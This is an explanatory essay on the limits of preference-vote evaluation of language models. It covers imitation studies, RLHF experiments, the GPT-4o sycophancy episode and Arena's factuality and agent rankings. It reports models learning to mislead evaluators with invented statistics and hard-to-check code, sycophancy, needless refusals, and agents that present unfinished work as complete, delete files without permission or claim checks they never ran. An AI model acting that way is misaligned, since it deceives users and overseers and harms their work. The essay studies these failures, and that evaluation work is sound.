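*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) examined training an open model to imitate ChatGPT's answers, a cheap way to build a chat model. Nearly all of the researchers had worked on Koala, a model built partly this way, so they had no obvious reason to want the method to fail. They used SFT on about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection, and 10,000 examples from Discord servers.

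Seventy-one crowdworkers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Three people judged each pair. The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as good as or better than ChatGPT's.

The researchers then tested factual knowledge with Natural Questions, a set of short questions about subjects covered in Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the expected one. ChatGPT scored 31%.

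| Base model | No imitation training | Trained on the broad mix of ChatGPT answers | Trained on ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on the broad mix lowered both models' scores and didn't improve their results on MMLU or a coding test, but it taught them ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model did so 13% of the time, and the imitation model with the most training data did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. When asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, the best imitation model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, much as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

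These results don't prove that the crowdworkers misjudged the answers they saw, because the human test and the factual test used different questions. Some of the drop on Natural Questions may come from format, since a model trained on long conversations may be worse at giving two-word answers. Gudibande and colleagues suspect something similar, and add that ChatGPT may have seen some of the test questions in training. Still, a developer who looked only at the votes would have thought that a model scoring 15 had nearly caught up with one scoring 31.

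The crowdworkers' ratings did contain useful information. The imitation models followed instructions far better than their base models, which often drifted off the task. Larger base models also got better ratings and better test results. The ratings were misleading mainly about how close the imitation models were to ChatGPT.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval can make errors harder to notice. It compared each of two models with about 7 billion parameters, one for questions about long texts and one for programming, before and after RLHF.

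In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could see the passage, but reading all of it would take most people about 15 minutes, so they had to rely partly on the model's argument. Evaluators earned $3 for each correct verdict and $1.50 for each wrong one.

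In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. The researchers determined the right verdicts for the reading task from people who had read the passages without a time limit, and for the programming task from an average of 34 tests per problem.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on Arena votes and another on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

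The table shows how the evaluators' verdicts changed after RLHF. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong verdicts by evaluators | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
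| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers in all three cases, but the models hardly became more accurate. In the second case, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

Evaluators spent as long on the answers from after RLHF as on the earlier ones, or slightly longer, so less effort doesn't explain the decline. When the researchers rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the problem came from the flawed training signals, not from reinforcement learning itself.

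Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The programs also became harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first, so evaluators depended more on their own simple tests. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the program written before RLHF.

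The programming result is the least surprising, because the researchers built that reward to copy superficial checking. The result with Arena votes is more relevant to preference tests, though the evaluators judged whether one answer was correct instead of choosing between two. Wen and colleagues didn't test longer time limits or more skilled evaluators, who would probably catch more errors. But the researchers suggest that people who vote on sites like Arena may spend only about a minute on an answer.

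The effect on a comparison is easy to calculate. If raters approve every correct answer and a share f of the wrong ones, a model that is right with probability a will look right with probability

a + (1 − a) × f

Suppose model P is right 80% of the time and raters approve 70% of its errors, while model Q is right 85% of the time and raters approve 47% of its errors. These approval rates are close to those in the first row of the table. Raters would then judge P right 94% of the time and Q 92%, so they would slightly favor P, although it makes a third more errors.

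### Harm to people who don't vote

On an open platform, the person who makes a request also judges the answers. Suppose a café owner asks for a fake review claiming that a rival café gave the writer food poisoning. Model A writes it, and model B refuses and offers to help promote the owner's café instead. The owner will probably vote for A, and the rival, who has the most to lose from A's answer, has no vote.

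Even a small number of these requests can affect a ranking. If 3% of prompts ask for something harmful, B refuses all of them and wins only 10% of those votes, and the two models are equally popular otherwise, B's overall win rate is

0.97 × 50% + 0.03 × 10% = 48.8%

On Arena's scale, B trails by about 8 points. That is four times the gap between the top two text models in September 2026.

However, voters are right to penalize many refusals. A model that won't explain how to kill a frozen program, because the question contains the word "kill", fails its user without protecting anyone. If it makes such mistakes on 3% of prompts and wins 10% of those votes and half of the rest, it also gets 48.8% overall. A model that refuses dangerous requests can therefore get the same vote share as one that misunderstands harmless ones. A tester can tell them apart by measuring how often each model helps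 with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

The low ratings for cautious answers in Hosking and colleagues' study are only weak evidence that raters dislike refusals in general, because caution changed the tone of the answers as well as the refusal rate. A better test would label the refusals in a large set of votes, add refusal as a term in the style-control formula, and estimate its effect separately for harmful and harmless requests.

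Organizers of a paid panel can ask raters to consider other people, as OpenAI did in its final evaluations of InstructGPT. But raters then need to know how to judge an answer that is safe only because it avoids the request.

Anthropic faced this problem with one of its early assistants, which tended to evade difficult requests. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for training a relatively harmless assistant from a short list of written principles, without human labels for harmful answers. One aim was to have the assistant explain its objections instead of giving evasive answers. This would reduce the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, since an explanation is more useful than a bare refusal.

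Harmlessness scores depend heavily on what testers tell raters about evasive answers. Suppose two models receive 100 dangerous requests and neither gives dangerous help. Model E replies "I can't help with that" every time, while model N explains the danger and suggests a safe alternative. Raters who consider only the risk of harm should call nearly every comparison a tie. If the testers tell raters to prefer the less evasive of two safe answers, N might win 80% of the votes and lead by about 240 Elo points for "harmlessness", although both models were equally safe.

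If the instructions let raters reward any answer that avoids the subject, a model can get a high harmlessness score without being useful. Readers therefore need the rating instructions from both projects to compare their harmlessness scores.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A rater who has just read an answer can't know how its advice will turn out, or how they will feel after a month of similar answers. OpenAI ran into this problem when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily.

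According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognized that this could be dangerous for people who relied emotionally on ChatGPT or had mental health problems.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users often give a thumbs-down because of a real problem, but they can also reward answers that agree with them, as the experiments on flattering answers showed. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that tested each change separately.

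Before the release, the company's automated tests generally looked good, and an A/B test with a small group of users suggested that people liked the update. Such tests use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Because the company had also used thumbs ratings in training, that part of the test was likely to share the bias it should have detected.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. They were mainly worried about its tone and style, and nobody specifically reported flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery before, but its pre-release checks didn't test for it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' vague concerns because the numbers were favorable and users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

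The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, blames too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account a few days later, OpenAI said it would:

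- add tests for flattery to its checks before release;
- treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to stop a release, even when A/B tests look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment on it before a wider release.

OpenAI didn't publish the A/B results, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update. The accounts don't measure its effects on people's lives either. They do show that a model can do well in a user preference test even though its developer decides within days that its behavior is unacceptable. User feedback helped expose the problem once many more people had used the model for longer, so the test missed it partly because it was too small and too short.

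Rare harms are especially hard to find in a small test. Suppose an update encourages a dangerous decision in one conversation out of 2,000. A test of 1,000 conversations has a 39% chance of including at least one such case, and that user might vote for the harmful answer. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If each had one conversation a week, the update would encourage a dangerous decision 250,000 times a week.

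### When preference is the right measure

For many requests, the user's preference is close to what a tester should measure. Someone who asks for a birthday poem for their sister knows better than any expert whether the poem sounds right. The same is true of the tone of an email, the length of an explanation, or the choice of a cat's name. If most people who make such requests prefer model A, A is the better model for those requests.

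Users can also judge many practical answers directly. A cook can tell whether a recipe uses only what is in the fridge, and someone who wrote a report can tell whether a summary left out its main point. Experts who overruled these votes would often be replacing the user's needs with their own taste.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that preference leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical requests, rather than performance on long tasks with real consequences. They base this mainly on *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which reports private testing and unequal access to data, but these problems don't show that voters respond only to persuasion. For example, both Arena's visitors and experts who checked facts with a search engine preferred GPT-4-Turbo to weaker models.

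A person can judge a poem by reading it, but judging a three-hour programming job takes more than reading the model's final message. For any kind of request, a tester can ask whether the user can notice a bad answer in time and whether it would harm anyone else. When the user can notice and nobody else is affected, votes are probably the best evidence available. Otherwise, the tester needs other evidence as well.

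### Tests used beside votes

The simplest addition to a preference test is a set of questions with known answers, as in the studies of imitation and RLHF. Such questions work well for facts, arithmetic and programs, but a fixed set covers only a small part of what people ask. Arena has instead begun to check the factual claims in its own battles.

When Arena launched its factuality ranking in July 2026, it had labeled more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 700,000 from about 40,000 search battles. It combines these labels with the votes in a single Bradley–Terry model, in which factuality has a default weight of 25%. According to Arena, a model that often makes false claims, or avoids them by being unhelpful, will have almost no chance of coming first.

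The 25% weight on factuality is a judgment about how much accuracy should matter. If the ranking were a simple weighted average of the preference and factuality scores, a model that led by 30 points on preference would keep first place until it fell 90 points behind on factuality. Someone looking for medical information would want a much higher weight on factuality than someone looking for jokes.

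Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines a claim as factual if verifiable information from credible online sources shows it to be true. This definition should catch an invented law in an email to a landlord. It is less useful when everything in an answer is true but the answer omits something important, such as a warning that two medicines are dangerous together. Arena launched the adjustment as an option that readers had to switch on, so the ranking most people saw did not include it.

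Language models can check far more answers than people can, but they have biases too. Arena reported in September 2026 that models acting as judges chose their own responses 70% more often than people chose them. If people chose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, for example, that model would choose them in 68%. A developer shouldn't use a model to grade its own answers, and should be careful about using closely related models.

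Votes are least suitable for *agents*, models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, such as repairing a program or preparing a spreadsheet. In June 2026, Arena introduced a ranking of agents that doesn't use pairwise votes. The site assigns a model to each session at random and compares the outcomes. Over many sessions, random assignment should even out differences between users and tasks, so the remaining difference in outcomes is an estimate of the model's effect.

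Arena (2026) began with five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success;
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints;
- whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it;
- how quickly the agent recovered after a command failed;
- whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist.

Only the last two signals are independent of the user's opinion. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone and present the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who is fooled may mark the task as a success and thank the agent, which would raise the agent's score on the first two signals. Arena later changed the signals in an update of 18 November 2026.

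In October 2026, Arena added a separate Alignment Index, based on 90,000 real agent sessions with 27 models. Arena lists GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models and reports that newer generations do better. But it found that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run. Users could easily miss both failures when deciding whether they liked the result.

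The sessions come from real work, so the index should include problems that the designers of a fixed test wouldn't have thought of. Serious failures may still be too rare to compare precisely how often each model causes them. The 90,000 sessions average about 3,300 per model. If one model deletes files without permission in one session out of 1,000 and another in one out of 500, Arena would expect about three cases from the first and seven from the second. Chance could easily hide or reverse that difference. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 23,500 sessions with each model.

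Arena describes the index as a measure of how well models act in line with human intent. An agent that deletes a user's files without asking clearly fails that test, but one that writes 50 fake reviews of a rival café at its user's request may pass. To find out whether a model would write the reviews, a tester has to give it harmful requests and count how often it carries them out.
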